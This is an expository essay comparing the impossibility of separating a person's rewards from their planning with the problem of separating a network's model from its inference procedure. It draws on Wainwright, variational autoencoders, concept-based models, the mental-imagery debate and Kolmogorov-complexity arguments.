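Statisticians have sometimes chosen a false model on purpose. *Estimating the "Wrong" Graphical Model* (Wainwright, 2006) studied how to remove noise from a set of related measurements, such as the pixels of an image. It used a Markov random field, a model of how strongly neighbouring variables tend to agree or disagree. The method estimates the strength of these links from clean examples, then uses the fitted model to reconstruct a new example from noisy measurements. Both steps require probabilities that are too slow to compute exactly, so Wainwright used the same approximate procedure for both.

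This method chooses the model for which the *approximate* procedure reproduces the frequencies seen in the clean examples. Let μ(θ) be the probabilities that exact inference derives from a model with link strengths θ, and τ(θ) those that the approximate procedure derives. If θ* is the true model and θ̂ the fitted one, then with unlimited data

τ(θ̂) = μ(θ*)

Since τ and μ are different functions, θ̂ generally differs from θ*, and more data does not bring it closer. But if the new observation is pure noise, the best reconstruction depends only on the probabilities in this equation, and the errors in the fitted model and the approximate procedure cancel exactly. Applying the approximate procedure to the true model would usually get these probabilities wrong.

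The cancellation is only partial once the new observation carries information. Wainwright proved a limit on the remaining error, using the fact that a small change in the evidence changes the approximate answers only slightly. When the observation has almost no noise, it is itself a good reconstruction, and the model hardly matters.

Wainwright tested this on a grid of 64 variables, with signal strength running from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). Up to a strength of about 0.4, the approximate procedure made larger errors with the true model than with the false one. Above that, the true model did slightly better. Someone who judged the models by their predictions would therefore have preferred the false one for much of the range. The compensation also depends on the procedure. When Wainwright fitted a model to belief propagation in a similar way, the error was up to 50% above the minimum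 for strongly linked variables. Belief propagation is a popular approximate method that can be unstable.

Neural networks called *variational autoencoders* learn a model and an inference procedure together. One part, the decoder, is a model of how a short hidden code z produces an image x. The other, the encoder, is an inference network that takes an image and approximates the posterior over codes. Training maximises

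log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) || p(z|x))

Here p(x) is the probability the model gives the image, p(z|x) is the model's exact posterior, and q(z|x) is the encoder's approximation. The KL term measures how far the approximation is from the exact posterior, and it is zero when they are the same. Training can reduce this term by improving the encoder or by changing the model until its exact posterior is one the encoder can represent.

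Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, found that the model does adapt in this way. They trained two autoencoders on pictures of clothing, one with an encoder restricted to simple bell-shaped distributions and one with a more flexible encoder. The two models fitted the pictures about equally well, with an estimated average log p(x) of −97.47 and −97.41. Cremer and colleagues then found the best bell-shaped approximation to each model's exact posterior. The KL term was about 3 for the model trained with the restricted encoder and about 35 for the other.

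The two models had therefore learned very different relations between codes and images, each suited to the procedure used to train it. In another experiment, on handwritten digits, larger decoders adapted better to the restricted encoder. As the decoder grew from no hidden layers to four, the KL term that remained with the best bell-shaped approximation fell from 3.9 to 1.6.

*Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues for using the encoder's influence on the model by limiting the encoder. This can keep both from fitting the training examples too closely, so a weaker inference procedure may lead to a better model.

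Cremer and colleagues could tell the model and the inference procedure apart because they had built them separately. They could keep a decoder fixed, train several new encoders for it and attribute any difference to inference. An observer with only the finished system's outputs could not make that comparison.

### Two readings of the same network

Li, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *On Neural Networks as Infinite Tree-Structured Probabilistic Graphical Models*, come close to writing down two decompositions of a single network. Each unit in their networks outputs a number between 0 and 1, using the same S-shaped function as the single-layer network that gave the Bayesian answer. If we read each unit as a yes-or-no variable and its output as the probability of "yes", the network's wiring describes a probabilistic model with one variable per unit.

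Under this reading, the network's inference is only approximate. Suppose a hidden unit outputs 0.5 and connects to the final unit with a weight of 4. Exact inference would average over both values of the hidden variable. If the variable is "yes", the final unit's probability is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.98, and if it is "no", the probability is 0.50, so the average is 0.74. The network instead treats the 0.5 as the variable's actual value and computes 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88.

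Li and colleagues then construct a different model for which 0.88 is the exact answer. They replace each hidden variable with L copies, give each copy its own copies of everything that feeds into it, and divide the connecting weights by L. With two copies, the exact answer in the example is 0.81. As L grows, the average of the copies settles at 0.5 and the answer approaches 0.88. In the limit, exact inference on an infinite tree of variables matches the network's output at every unit.

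The same network can thus be described as either a small model with approximate inference or an infinite model with exact inference. Li and colleagues prefer the infinite model because its gradients, the slopes that guide training, also match the network's. This is a reasonable way to choose, but it relies on how the network learned as well as what it outputs.

The closest match to the general ambiguity comes from research on networks that classify images in two stages. The first stage extracts *concepts*, such as the digits in a picture, and the second derives a label from them. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) examines when training on the labels alone will recover the intended version of both stages. The paper calls the second stage an "inference layer", but that stage holds the rule connecting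 causes (the concepts) to labels, so in the terms used here it is nearer to a model. The first stage, which works out the concepts from the image, is nearer to inference. The match is loose, but in both cases two unknown parts produce one known result.

Even when the second stage is fixed, the first can confuse concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues mention a driving system with the traffic laws built in, which might confuse pedestrians with red lights because both mean that the car must stop. The problem grows when the network learns both stages. In one of their examples, a network sees two handwritten digits and must decide whether their sum is odd. The training pairs are two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. A network can fit them all by recording only whether each digit is odd (1) or even (0) and subtracting the second value from the first. It then wrongly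 returns −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one.

Adding the missing pairs to the training data does not resolve the ambiguity. We can see this by applying Bortolotti and colleagues' formula for the number of unintended solutions to a miniature version in which both the digits and the concepts are either odd or even. There are 256 possible first stages and 16 possible second stages, or 4,096 combinations. Of these, 384 fit the three kinds of training pair. When the fourth kind is added, 168 still fit, and they give the right answer in every possible case. Only 8 of the 168 use the intended concepts, even if we count those that swap the two digits or exchange the labels "odd" and "even". In one of the other 160, the first stage already works out whether the sum is odd and the second repeats the result.

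In experiments, Bortolotti and colleagues found that such solutions can severely affect these networks, and that remedies which work when the second stage is fixed often fail when the network learns it. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, describes the problem as arising when the training data give the correct labels but not the correct concepts.

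## How exact is the parallel between the two problems?

The driver and the network pose problems of the same form. An observer sees a result y and supposes that some function g produced it from some argument x:

y = g(x)

The observer knows neither g nor x. For the driver, y is the policy, x is the reward function and g is the planner. For the network, y is its complete set of answers, x is the model and g is the inference procedure. The impossibility proof uses nothing else about either case. The constant function that always returns y fits any x.

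The subtler alternatives have a common form too. Take any reversible change h to the argument, and let a new function g′ undo that change before applying g. Then

g′(h(x)) = g(h⁻¹(h(x))) = g(x) = y

so h(x) and g′ fit as well as x and g did. If h reverses the sign of every score, g′ is Armstrong and Mindermann's negated planner. If h multiplies the model's prior odds by 9, g′ is the procedure that divides them by 9 again. If h squares each test's likelihood ratio, g′ counts the evidence at half weight.

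| Role | Driver | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Observed result (y) | Policy | Complete set of answers |
| Unknown argument (x) | Reward function | Model |
| Unknown function (g) | Planner | Inference procedure |
| The function does all the work | Indifferent planner, zero reward | Constant procedure, any model |
| The argument does all the work | Greedy planner, reward for following the policy | Lookup procedure, list of stored answers |
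| Both parts reversed | Negated planner, negated reward | Procedure that subtracts its answer from 1, model with "ill" and "healthy" exchanged |
| A correction moved between the parts | A bias against the motorway, or a dislike of it | A factor of 9 in the procedure, or in the prior |

The indifferent, greedy and negated pairs come from Armstrong and Mindermann. No source matches them with the network's pairs, so the correspondence between the two columns is an analogy based only on their shared form.

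The exchanged model is the closest counterpart to a negated reward. In it, 90% of patients are ill, and each test is positive for 20% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones. After two positive tests, exact inference on this model gives a probability of 0.36. The procedure then subtracts this from 1, which gives the same 0.64 as before.

In practice, the most likely confusion is over whether a correction belongs in the reward or in the planning. The driver who scored the motorway 0.3 too low might instead plan perfectly and dislike the motorway by that amount.

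### An older case: mental images

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about what the mind holds when someone pictures an object. Some thought it was something like a picture, a spatial array of points, while others thought it was a set of *propositions*, abstract statements about the object's parts and how they fit together. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not settle the dispute, because one can test a representation only together with the processes that use it, and a change in the processes can make up for a change in the representation.

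His main example was an experiment in which Cooper and Shepard (1973) showed people a tilted letter and asked whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. On the pictorial account, the mind stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares. It rotates the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored upright copy. A letter that starts further from upright needs more steps, so it takes longer.

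Anderson then wrote a propositional account of the letter R. It lists six line segments, their lengths, the angles between them and the direction of each important point from the letter's axis. To "rotate" this letter, the mind changes the directions by a few degrees at a time and leaves everything else unchanged. The number of steps is the same as before, so the account predicts the same response times. Once upright, a letter and its mirror image differ only in these directions, which is enough to give the right answer.

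The general argument divides the mind's work into three stages. An encoding process turns a stimulus into a representation, a process T turns one representation into another, and a process D turns a representation into a response. Let f be a one-to-one function that translates each picture into propositions and whose inverse translates them back. The propositional account then needs the processes

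T* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹ and D* = D ∘ f⁻¹

where ∘ means that the function on the right acts first. If T turns picture A into picture B, then T* turns f(A) into f(B), and D* gives f(B) the response that D gives B. This is the construction with h again, except that f appears twice in T* because T returns a representation as well as receiving one.

Translating into a picture and back at every step seems wasteful, and the two accounts predict the same times only if the translation adds no time. Anderson replied that the formula is only a proof that a suitable process exists. A simpler process may do the same job. For the letter, changing a few angles replaces the whole translation.

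Anderson's theorem is narrower than Armstrong and Mindermann's, which covers every reward function. Anderson requires the new representation to preserve every distinction the old one made, because the stimulus can affect the response only through the representation. If the representation is the same for the letter R and its mirror image, no later process can distinguish them. A planner has no such restriction, since it can return a policy without using the reward. An inference procedure can likewise produce its result without using the model, because it receives the test results directly. In this respect, the two problems resemble each other more than either resembles mental imagery.

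Anderson observed in a footnote that representation and process are not quite interchangeable. One can find a process to suit any given representation, but not always a representation to suit a given process, because a process works only on certain kinds of input. The same asymmetry holds for the driver, since every reward function has a planner that fits but a few planners fit no reward function. It also holds for the network. If a network returned 0.64 when both tests were positive and 0.10 otherwise, exact inference could not produce those answers from any model in which the tests are independent given the disease. The evidence can therefore conflict with an assumption about g, but never with an assumption about x alone.

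### What the critics conceded and denied

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, denied that the theorem supported Anderson's conclusions. He alleged five fallacies, including the belief that an invertible function links the corresponding states of rival theories. If he was right that no such function links images to propositions, the theorem does not apply to them. Anderson had assumed that propositions could capture all the information in a picture, which he thought was generally accepted. Hayes-Roth also held that differences in representation can produce qualitative differences in performance.

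Pylyshyn (1979), in *The rate of "mental rotation" of images*, agreed that one can in principle alter either a representation or its process to offset a change in the other, and he had himself said that psychologists should study the two as a pair. But he denied that two such pairs explain the behaviour equally well. A mechanism invented to fit one experiment has to fit others too, and one that needs a new adjustment each time is ad hoc. Physics allows the same trade-off between mass and force, since one could misstate a body's mass and adjust the forces to suit. Physicists reject such schemes because they lose generality, and Pylyshyn thought psychology was in no worse a position than physics.

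Pylyshyn offered an experiment to show that evidence could bear on the question. Shepard and Metzler had found in 1971 that the time people take to compare two figures increases linearly with the angle between them. The psychologist Attneave could not imagine how to explain this without something like a rotating picture. Pylyshyn reasoned that if people rotate the whole image before comparing, each extra degree should add the same time whatever the comparison involves. He asked people whether a tilted shape was part of a larger figure. The apparent speed of rotation varied with practice, the figure and the shape, and was higher when the shape formed a natural part of the figure. He concluded that people compare figures piece by piece.

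The result counts against one combination of picture and process, not against pictures in general. Anderson had already said that disproving a model disproves all its equivalents, so the propositional model equivalent to whole-image rotation fails too. Pylyshyn also said that part of the theory could be rescued by supposing that more complex images are "heavier" and turn more slowly. He found this implausible, and it would not explain why the speed depended on a comparison made after the rotation.

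In the driver example, his appeal to generality counts against a planner that someone patches after each new observation, but not against the negated planner, which matches the original in every environment without patches. The half-weight procedure likewise matches exact inference for every combination of tests. A preference for theories that cover new cases cannot decide between the members of either pair, because both members cover the same cases.

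In a later talk, *Rules and Representations*, Pylyshyn (1988) distinguished two ways theories can be equivalent. They are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* only if they also describe the same internal steps and states. Suppose one theory calculates a person's response time from an equation, while in another the time follows from the number of operations performed. Psychologists would prefer the second even if both predicted every response correctly.

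This explains why weak equivalence does not satisfy scientists, but Anderson's propositional account of the letter also goes through one step for each step of the rotation, so counting steps does not distinguish the two accounts. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that when rival programs produce the same behaviour, any evidence for one of them has to be indirect evidence about the states between input and output.

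Anderson was untroubled by the result. He noted that no existing model came close to explaining all the findings on imagery, and he thought building one that did was more worthwhile than choosing between pictures and propositions. That attitude suits a science that aims to predict behaviour, but it doesn't help someone who needs the driver's reward to plan a better journey.

### Where the two problems differ

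A model describes something outside the network, so we can check it. If a hospital's records show that 10% of patients have the disease, the even-prior model is false. No similar records show how much the driver values a view of the sea. Even if some things are objectively worth wanting, the driver may not want them.

However, the records identify the true model, which may not be the model the network uses. In the training example, the network gave perfect answers using a false model. Inferring the network's model from the true one requires assuming that its model is accurate, which is much like assuming that a driver plans well.

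For some purposes, though, nobody needs the network's own model. A hospital that wants good diagnoses can build a new model from its records and apply exact inference. *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* describes a design that keeps the model and inference separate from the start. For the board game Go, a world model would capture the few rules, and a trained "inference machine" would learn to find good answers quickly without a long search. One can test such a world model on games it has not seen. A driver's reward has no similar substitute, because the aim is to serve this particular driver.

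The two problems also differ in how much access we have to the system. An engineer can copy a network, run it repeatedly on the same input, read every weight and change one at a time, while a person's planner is mostly out of reach. This doesn't change the form of the problem, and access alone may not separate the parts. Anderson thought that observing pictures or propositions in the brain would settle the imagery debate, but that the available physiological evidence was far too indirect. For example, damage to the right side of the brain tends to impair spatial tasks. That side might hold pictures, propositions about visible things, or only the procedures for spatial tasks, which would then work on the same propositions as everything else. Similarly, finding which part of a network matters for a diagnosis could leave us unsure whether that part belongs to the model or to the procedure.

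The two problems differ in the harm a mistake does. A wrong decomposition of a network does no harm while the network is left intact and used for its original task. Suppose an engineer moves it to a clinic where 30% of patients have the disease and enters that figure as the model's prior. The correct probability after two positive tests is now 87%. Exact inference gives this answer, but the procedure that divides the odds by 9 gives 43%. The half-weight procedure also gives 87%, because its fault is in how it handles the tests, not the prior. It fails if the second test is replaced with one that is positive in 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. At the original hospital, the correct probability after two positive results would then be 80%, but half-weighting gives 57%.

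Errors of this kind come to light as patients turn out to be ill or well. A wrong reward has no such check, because a machine that maximises it will score better and better by that reward, however much the driver loses. The driver can complain, but the machine can learn from the complaint only if it already assumes something about how complaints relate to wants. A false model can be just as dangerous if a machine uses it to choose treatments and nobody follows up the patients, so the contrast depends partly on how people use the model and the reward.

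### Fact or stance?

Some of these arguments assume that the driver really has one reward function and the network one model. Armstrong rejects this assumption for preferences. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he writes that an agent's having certain preferences is an interpretation that someone adopts for a purpose, not a fact about the world.

Armstrong builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*. Taking this stance towards something means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. The approach works well for a Go-playing program, but the laws of physics work better for a planet. Dennett uses the stance to predict behaviour, whereas Armstrong wants to find preferences that a machine could satisfy. A split between rewards and planning that predicts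 well may be useless for that purpose.

Armstrong thinks the split between wants and mistakes feels like a fact because evolution gave people similar machinery for understanding one another. We apply the same machinery to the weather when we say that Thor is angry, an explanation that is easy for us to think of but far more complicated than electromagnetism. An artificial system without this machinery might predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and Armstrong writes that it "would not be wrong."

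The post answers a commenter, Veedrac, who objected again in the comments. Veedrac would rather have a happy life than one of pure agony, and thinks that anyone who denies this is mistaken about the world. In Veedrac's view, the reward function only puts that preference into numbers. Temperature is similar, since we could choose a scale that gives hotter things higher or lower numbers, but some things really are hotter than others. On this view, Armstrong has shown that the scale is arbitrary, but that does not make the preference subjective.

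The comparison with temperature only partly supports Veedrac. Choosing between a reward and its negation is like using an unmarked thermometer to decide how to heat a room, because you must know which way the scale runs. Temperature's direction can be found from the fact that heat flows from hotter things to colder ones. Veedrac's equivalent is the emotional state itself, which a sufficiently intelligent observer could supposedly recognise as good or bad. Armstrong denies that a generic outside observer would find any specific set of preferences in us. He thinks it is enough that people can partly define their preferences through empathy and reflection, as long as a machine learns to divide them in the same way.

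The theorem does not rule out either view, since a realist can accept that behaviour fits many decompositions. Pylyshyn argued that a claim about mental representations can be true or false even if nobody yet knows how to test it. But he did not think that every useful description picks out a part of the system. Planets follow rules that we can write down, without using a representation of them. Early vision works as if it assumed that light comes from above and that most surfaces are smooth, but nobody believes that it looks these assumptions up. Sherlock Holmes, by contrast, uses his beliefs about criminals when he interprets a clue.

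Pylyshyn suggested that one sign of separate rules in a system is that we can add or remove them individually, as we can with traffic rules. He was writing about rules and representations, but the test also applies to rewards and models. Suppose a navigation program reads a score for each road from a file, then searches for the route with the highest total. It has a reward function in this strong sense, because changing one score changes the routes in a predictable way. A diagnostic program that reads the prior from a hospital database has part of a model in the same sense. The single-layer network does not, because none of its weights holds the prior alone. Armstrong's button-pressing agent has no separate store of wants either, which may be why three accounts of it remained plausible even to someone who knew its whole program.

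The answer may therefore vary from one system to another. Some systems have parts that an engineer could point to, while we can only take a stance towards others. It is a question for neuroscience whether a brain keeps the driver's wants separate, as the navigation program does, or has them only in the way that early vision has its assumptions.

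## Does preferring the simplest explanation decide either case?

Armstrong and Mindermann claim that Occam's razor, scientists' usual preference for the simplest theory that fits the data, cannot separate rewards from planning. This would be unusual, because impossibility results of this kind often disappear once simpler hypotheses get more weight. Occam's razor also seems an obvious reason to reject the hypothesis that the driver wants to waste time and plans backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann prove part of their claim and support the rest with arguments that one can reasonably doubt.

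### Measuring simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity of an object x in a programming language L, written K_L(x), is the length of the shortest program in L that outputs x. A string of a million 1s has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because the shortest program that prints it has to contain essentially the whole record.

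An observer can turn this measure into a preference by giving each planner–reward pair a prior probability proportional to 2 to the power −K_L. A pair that needs 10 more bits than another then starts out about 1,000 times less probable. If both pairs reproduce the driver's policy, watching the driver never changes that ratio, so any preference between them depends only on their simplicity.

An object's complexity depends on the language used to measure it. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another, given an interpreter, so an object's complexity in the two languages differs by at most the length of an interpreter. That length is the same for every object, but it can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a language in which the string "0" encodes the correct planner and reward, while every other pair needs an extremely long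 program. Occam's razor would select the correct pair in this language, but only because the language's designer already knew it. There is no agreed definition of a "reasonable" language, so the theorem needs a condition that excludes languages like this one.

### Why the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any

The condition concerns six basic operations, which a reasonable language should be able to express in short programs:

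1. Pair a planner with the zero reward.
2. Pair a reward with the greedy planner.
3. Apply a planner to a reward, which gives a policy.
4. Negate both parts of a pair.
5. Turn a policy into the indifferent planner that always returns it.
6. Turn a policy into the reward for following it.

Chaining these operations turns any pair into a degenerate one. Operations 3, 5 and 1, in that order, run the planner on the reward, build the indifferent planner from the resulting policy and attach the zero reward. Operations 3, 6 and 2 lead to the greedy planner with the reward for following the policy, and operation 4 then negates that pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call these three chains F₁, F₂ and F₃, and operation 4 by itself F₄. The *F-complexity* of a language is the most that any of the four can add to the complexity of any pair:

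max [K_L(Fᵢ(p, R)) − K_L(p, R)]

A language is *c-reasonable* if its F-complexity is at most c, for some intuitively small c. The greedy planner's search for the highest score, for example, takes only a loop, a comparison and a stored value in most languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also call two complexities comparable if they are within c of each other.

**Proposition 7.** In a c-reasonable language, the three degenerate pairs are within c of the lowest complexity of any pair compatible with the policy.

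*Proof.* Each of F₁, F₂ and F₃ turns the simplest compatible pair into a degenerate pair and adds at most c to the complexity.

The proof holds even if the degenerate pairs are not the simplest. Suppose the driver passes a million junctions, and at each one follows the biased rule of taking 0.3 off the motorway's score and choosing the road with the higher score. If the observer already has a map with all the travel times, a few lines of code describe this planner and its reward for saving time. Writing out the policy in full would take a million bits, but the indifferent planner can instead contain the same few lines, run them, and ignore whatever reward it receives. It is then slightly longer than the sensible pair.

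**Proposition 8.** In a c-reasonable language, the complexities of any compatible pair (p, R) and its negation (−p, −R) differ by at most c.

*Proof.* Negating a pair adds at most c to its complexity. Negating it again restores the original pair and also adds at most c, so the two pairs' complexities differ by at most c.

For the driver, the negated pair may even be shorter. The reward for saving time is minus the journey time, and the reward for wasting time is the same expression without the minus sign. An instruction to pick the lower score is as short as one to pick the higher.

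Two descriptions whose lengths are "comparable", meaning within the margin c, can still have very different prior probabilities. A hundred bits is very little in a description of a person, but it changes the prior probability by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. An observer who took the prior literally would treat that difference as overwhelming evidence. This would be a mistake because description lengths depend on the language used. A language with a built-in command for the minimum but none for the maximum slightly favours anti-rational planners, and nothing about the driver makes that language wrong. If a difference can reverse between two equally reasonable languages, it reflects the choice of language.

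### Is the intended pair far from the minimum?

Neither proposition establishes the complexity of the intended pair, which matches people's judgements about what someone wants and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this pair is not close to the minimum complexity (Conjecture 9). If they are right, Occam's razor would favour the degenerate pairs over it. They call their case for the conjecture "mostly qualitative", since anyone who could define the intended pair precisely enough for a proof would probably have solved the original problem.

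Armstrong and Mindermann first argue that human irrationality is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of a person must give the strength of this *anchoring bias* for each kind of purchase and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair therefore implies a detailed pattern of regret across all the situations a person might face, while the indifferent and greedy pairs imply no regret at all. Armstrong and Mindermann compare judging other people's mistakes to social skills, which come easily to us but are very hard to program.

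The second argument is that these judgements depend on who makes them. Miller (1984) found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky (1974) found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their answer after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of questions can also affect what people say they value. Any account of a person's biases therefore contains information about the culture, personality and recent history of whoever gave it, and this information is not in the policy of the person being described.

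Many people have tried and failed to find a simple way to infer what someone wants from their behaviour. For example, economists' theory of revealed preference assumes that people choose rationally, but someone who fails at an achievable task did not necessarily want to fail.

None of these arguments compares the intended pair with the shortest program for the policy, which is the comparison that matters. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the indifferent planner has to reproduce every effect of social security numbers on what people will pay for chocolate. Leaving out the label "bias" doesn't make it shorter. Extra information also doesn't always require extra length. Every program that generates a policy contains facts that the policy doesn't, such as whether the program uses a double negation, yet the length of the shortest such program is by definition the policy's complexity. The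 history of failure shows that the intended pair is hard to find, but many very short programs would be hard to find too.

The intended pair may therefore be the simplest way to generate the policy. Each degenerate pair would then contain the intended one, as the indifferent planner did in the case of the million junctions, and would be slightly longer because of the wrapping. This is consistent with both propositions.

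A standard identity about Kolmogorov complexity, which Armstrong and Mindermann don't use, shows exactly what is at stake. For any compatible pair, up to a small constant,

K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π*)

where π* is the shortest program for the policy π, and the last term is the number of further bits needed to specify the pair for someone who already has π*. Proposition 7 says that this term is small for the degenerate pairs. Conjecture 9 says that it is large for the intended pair, and the rival hypothesis says that it is small.

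Suppose that among the million junctions there are 1,000 scattered exceptions, where the driver takes the coast road although the biased rule favours the motorway. Listing them takes about 11,400 bits. The simplest explanation might treat all the exceptions as choices the driver enjoys, or all of them as mistakes. But suppose the driver enjoys the view at half of them and was absent-minded at the other half, with no pattern separating the two. The true explanation then needs about 1,000 more bits to sort the exceptions into the two kinds, so Occam's razor disfavours it at odds of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to one. If instead the exceptions were exactly the junctions with a view of the sea, and the map marked these, an explanation that mentioned the view could predict them without a list. It would be thousands of bits shorter than any explanation that left out the view, so Occam's razor would strongly favour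 it.

The conjecture therefore depends on how closely our distinction between wants and mistakes follows regularities in behaviour. Its defenders can correctly say that the intended pair produces both the policy and a record of which acts are biased, so it must be at least as complex as the two together. But this makes the pair longer than the policy's shortest program only if the record is hard to derive from that program. Nobody has found a simple derivation so far, but this is only weak evidence for the conjecture, since nobody has the shortest program for a human policy either.

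Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence about disagreement seems stronger. If two cultures disagree about which parts of the same behaviour reflect wants and which are mistakes, at most one of their accounts can be the simplest, and it may not be the one we would endorse. The shortest program for a person's behaviour may not divide into a planner and a reward at all. It may have many components, and someone would still have to decide which ones a machine should serve and which it should improve on.

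On the other hand, people do seem to use simplicity when they judge one another. Consider someone who claims to care about the poor, but gives little, gives only in public and never checks whether the money helps. We could suppose that they care but have a separate failing in each case, or that they want to look caring, which explains all of this behavior at once. Many of us would choose the second explanation, partly because it is simpler. Someone who thinks that this person really does care has to reject Occam's razor here.

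In a later short talk, Armstrong says that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be that people are fully rational, fully anti-rational or without preferences. This goes further than Proposition 7, which puts such explanations near the minimum complexity but not at it. He also warns against drawing conclusions from toy examples, because a realistic agent can be interpreted in far more ways. A program that only searches through all its options is so short that it has few possible interpretations, and choosing between them takes little extra information.

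Proposition 8 holds however this dispute is resolved. Even if the intended pair were the simplest, its exact opposite would be at most c more complex.

### Laws and initial conditions

The case for Conjecture 9 may prove too much. Physicists describe the history of the world, E, as the result of applying laws, L, to initial conditions, C, so that L(C) = E. This split also has degenerate versions. The initial conditions could be an empty void, with a law that E happens regardless, or they could be E itself, with laws that do nothing. Each of these pairs is only slightly longer than the simplest pair that generates E. The true laws and initial conditions are also complicated and contain more information than E, and physicists have not finished finding them. If facts like these showed that Occam's razor cannot identify what people want, they would also seem to show that it cannot identify the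 laws of nature, which few scientists would accept.

One difference is that a physicist who only wants to predict E can use any pair that generates it. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two physical theories make identical predictions, no data will change their relative probability, and that this probability doesn't matter in practice because either theory will do. A machine that only predicts the driver can also use any pair that generates the driver's behavior, but a machine that acts on the driver's behalf cannot.

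However, we also use physics to work out what *would* have happened, and for that the split between laws and initial conditions matters. To work out whether a nuclear war would have started if someone had published the launch codes on the internet, we change the initial conditions and keep the laws. If the law is just that E happens, we reach the dangerous conclusion that publishing the codes would have changed nothing. We can avoid the split by adding the imagined event to the record of the past and using a predictor to work out what comes next. But the predictor can do this well only if it has captured something that stays the same when the conditions change.

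Physicists can look for what stays the same because they see the same laws act under many different conditions. They can drop a ball from one metre, then from two, and check that a single rule covers both. We can't do this with the planner, because we only ever see it applied to one reward function. Paying the driver £10 to take the motorway changes the driver's environment but not the unknown reward function, which already includes how much the driver wants £10. The closest equivalent to dropping the ball from a new height would be to give the driver new wants and watch the same planner work on them.

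This difference answers the objection that the argument would make physics impossible, but it doesn't prove Conjecture 9. It explains why physicists often don't need Occam's razor to choose between the members of such pairs, whereas an observer of behaviour has no other basis for choosing.

### Penalising slow programs

Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on how long a program runs. A very short program might simulate a universe with simple laws until some inhabitant happens to write down the driver's policy, then output it. A human brain has limited time, so an explanation of its behaviour should arguably be fast to run as well as short. A *speed prior* favours programs that are both.

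Speed appears to count against one of the degenerate pairs. The greedy planner scores every action using the reward for following the policy, which requires running the policy each time to see whether the action matches. At a junction with three possible turns, the pair runs the policy three times when once would be enough.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures of this kind in an appendix. Let l be the length of a program and t the time taken to run the planner's program on the reward's program. The measures, each for the best choice of programs, are

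Kt = l(planner) + l(reward) + log t

KT = l(planner) + l(reward) + t

Running the policy three times instead of once adds only about 1.6 bits to Kt, if the logarithm is to base 2. But if the policy takes a million steps to choose a turn, the two unnecessary runs add two million to KT.

Neither measure affects the indifferent planner, which doesn't use the reward and so takes about as long to run as the policy itself. For the greedy pair, Armstrong and Mindermann avoid the wasted runs by letting the planner read the reward's source code. They write the reward as a recognisable wrapper around the policy's program. A modified greedy planner checks for this wrapper and, if it finds it, runs the policy once and returns the result. Otherwise, it searches for the highest score as usual. Its output is always the same as the ordinary greedy planner's. Their Proposition 10 uses this method to extend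 Proposition 7 to both measures, though they only sketch the proof.

The appendix does not extend Proposition 8 to Kt, but a similar result is easy to see. If reversing a sign takes no longer than looking up a score, then doing so each time the planner consults a score at most doubles the running time, which adds at most one bit to Kt. Replacing "highest" with "lowest" in the planner's code often avoids the extra running time.

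Like Proposition 7, Proposition 10 shows only that degenerate pairs are near the minimum, so the intended pair could still be the best under a speed prior. That would be more plausible if people's brains computed what to do from a separate store of wants, because the intended pair would then resemble an efficient program that already exists.

Other adjustments fail more clearly. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the indifferent planner, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but we can build new ones by dividing the states. At half the junctions, the planner could ignore the reward and return the driver's usual turn. At the other half, it could be greedy, with a reward for taking that turn. We could keep adding rules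 to exclude such pairs, but enough rules would amount to a description of the intended pair, and writing them would require already knowing what to look for.

### What simplicity can decide for a network

Preferring the simplest explanation at first looks much more useful for a network that makes diagnoses. With n yes-or-no tests, a list of stored answers needs 2ⁿ entries, while a model in which the tests are independent given the disease needs 2n + 1 numbers. For twenty tests, that is 1,048,576 entries against 41 numbers, or about 33.6 million bits against 1,312 at 32 bits each.

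This calculation measures the space needed to *store* the list. The list's Kolmogorov complexity is lower, because a program containing the 41 numbers and Bayes' rule can print all the entries. The list and a lookup procedure together are therefore only slightly more complex than exact inference, for the same reason as in Proposition 7. But storage does limit a network, which would have to keep a million unrelated answers in its weights. If it had room for only a few dozen numbers and computed each answer when asked, it would no longer be using a table in any useful sense.

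The storage argument also depends on the disease. If the tests can interact in any way, a full model needs 2ⁿ − 1 probabilities for the sick, the same number for the healthy, and a prior. For twenty tests that is 2,097,151 numbers, about twice as many as the list. Preferring the smaller description would then mean choosing the list over the true model.

Even when the tests are independent, the argument rules out only the list. The following table compares the list with the other decompositions of a network with twenty tests, including the model with "ill" and "healthy" swapped.

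| Decomposition | Numbers in the model | Change to the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | 41 | None |
| Even prior | 40, and a prior of 0.5 | Multiplies the odds by one stored number |
| Strong tests | 41 | Counts the evidence at half weight |
| Exchanged labels | 41 | Subtracts the answer from 1 |
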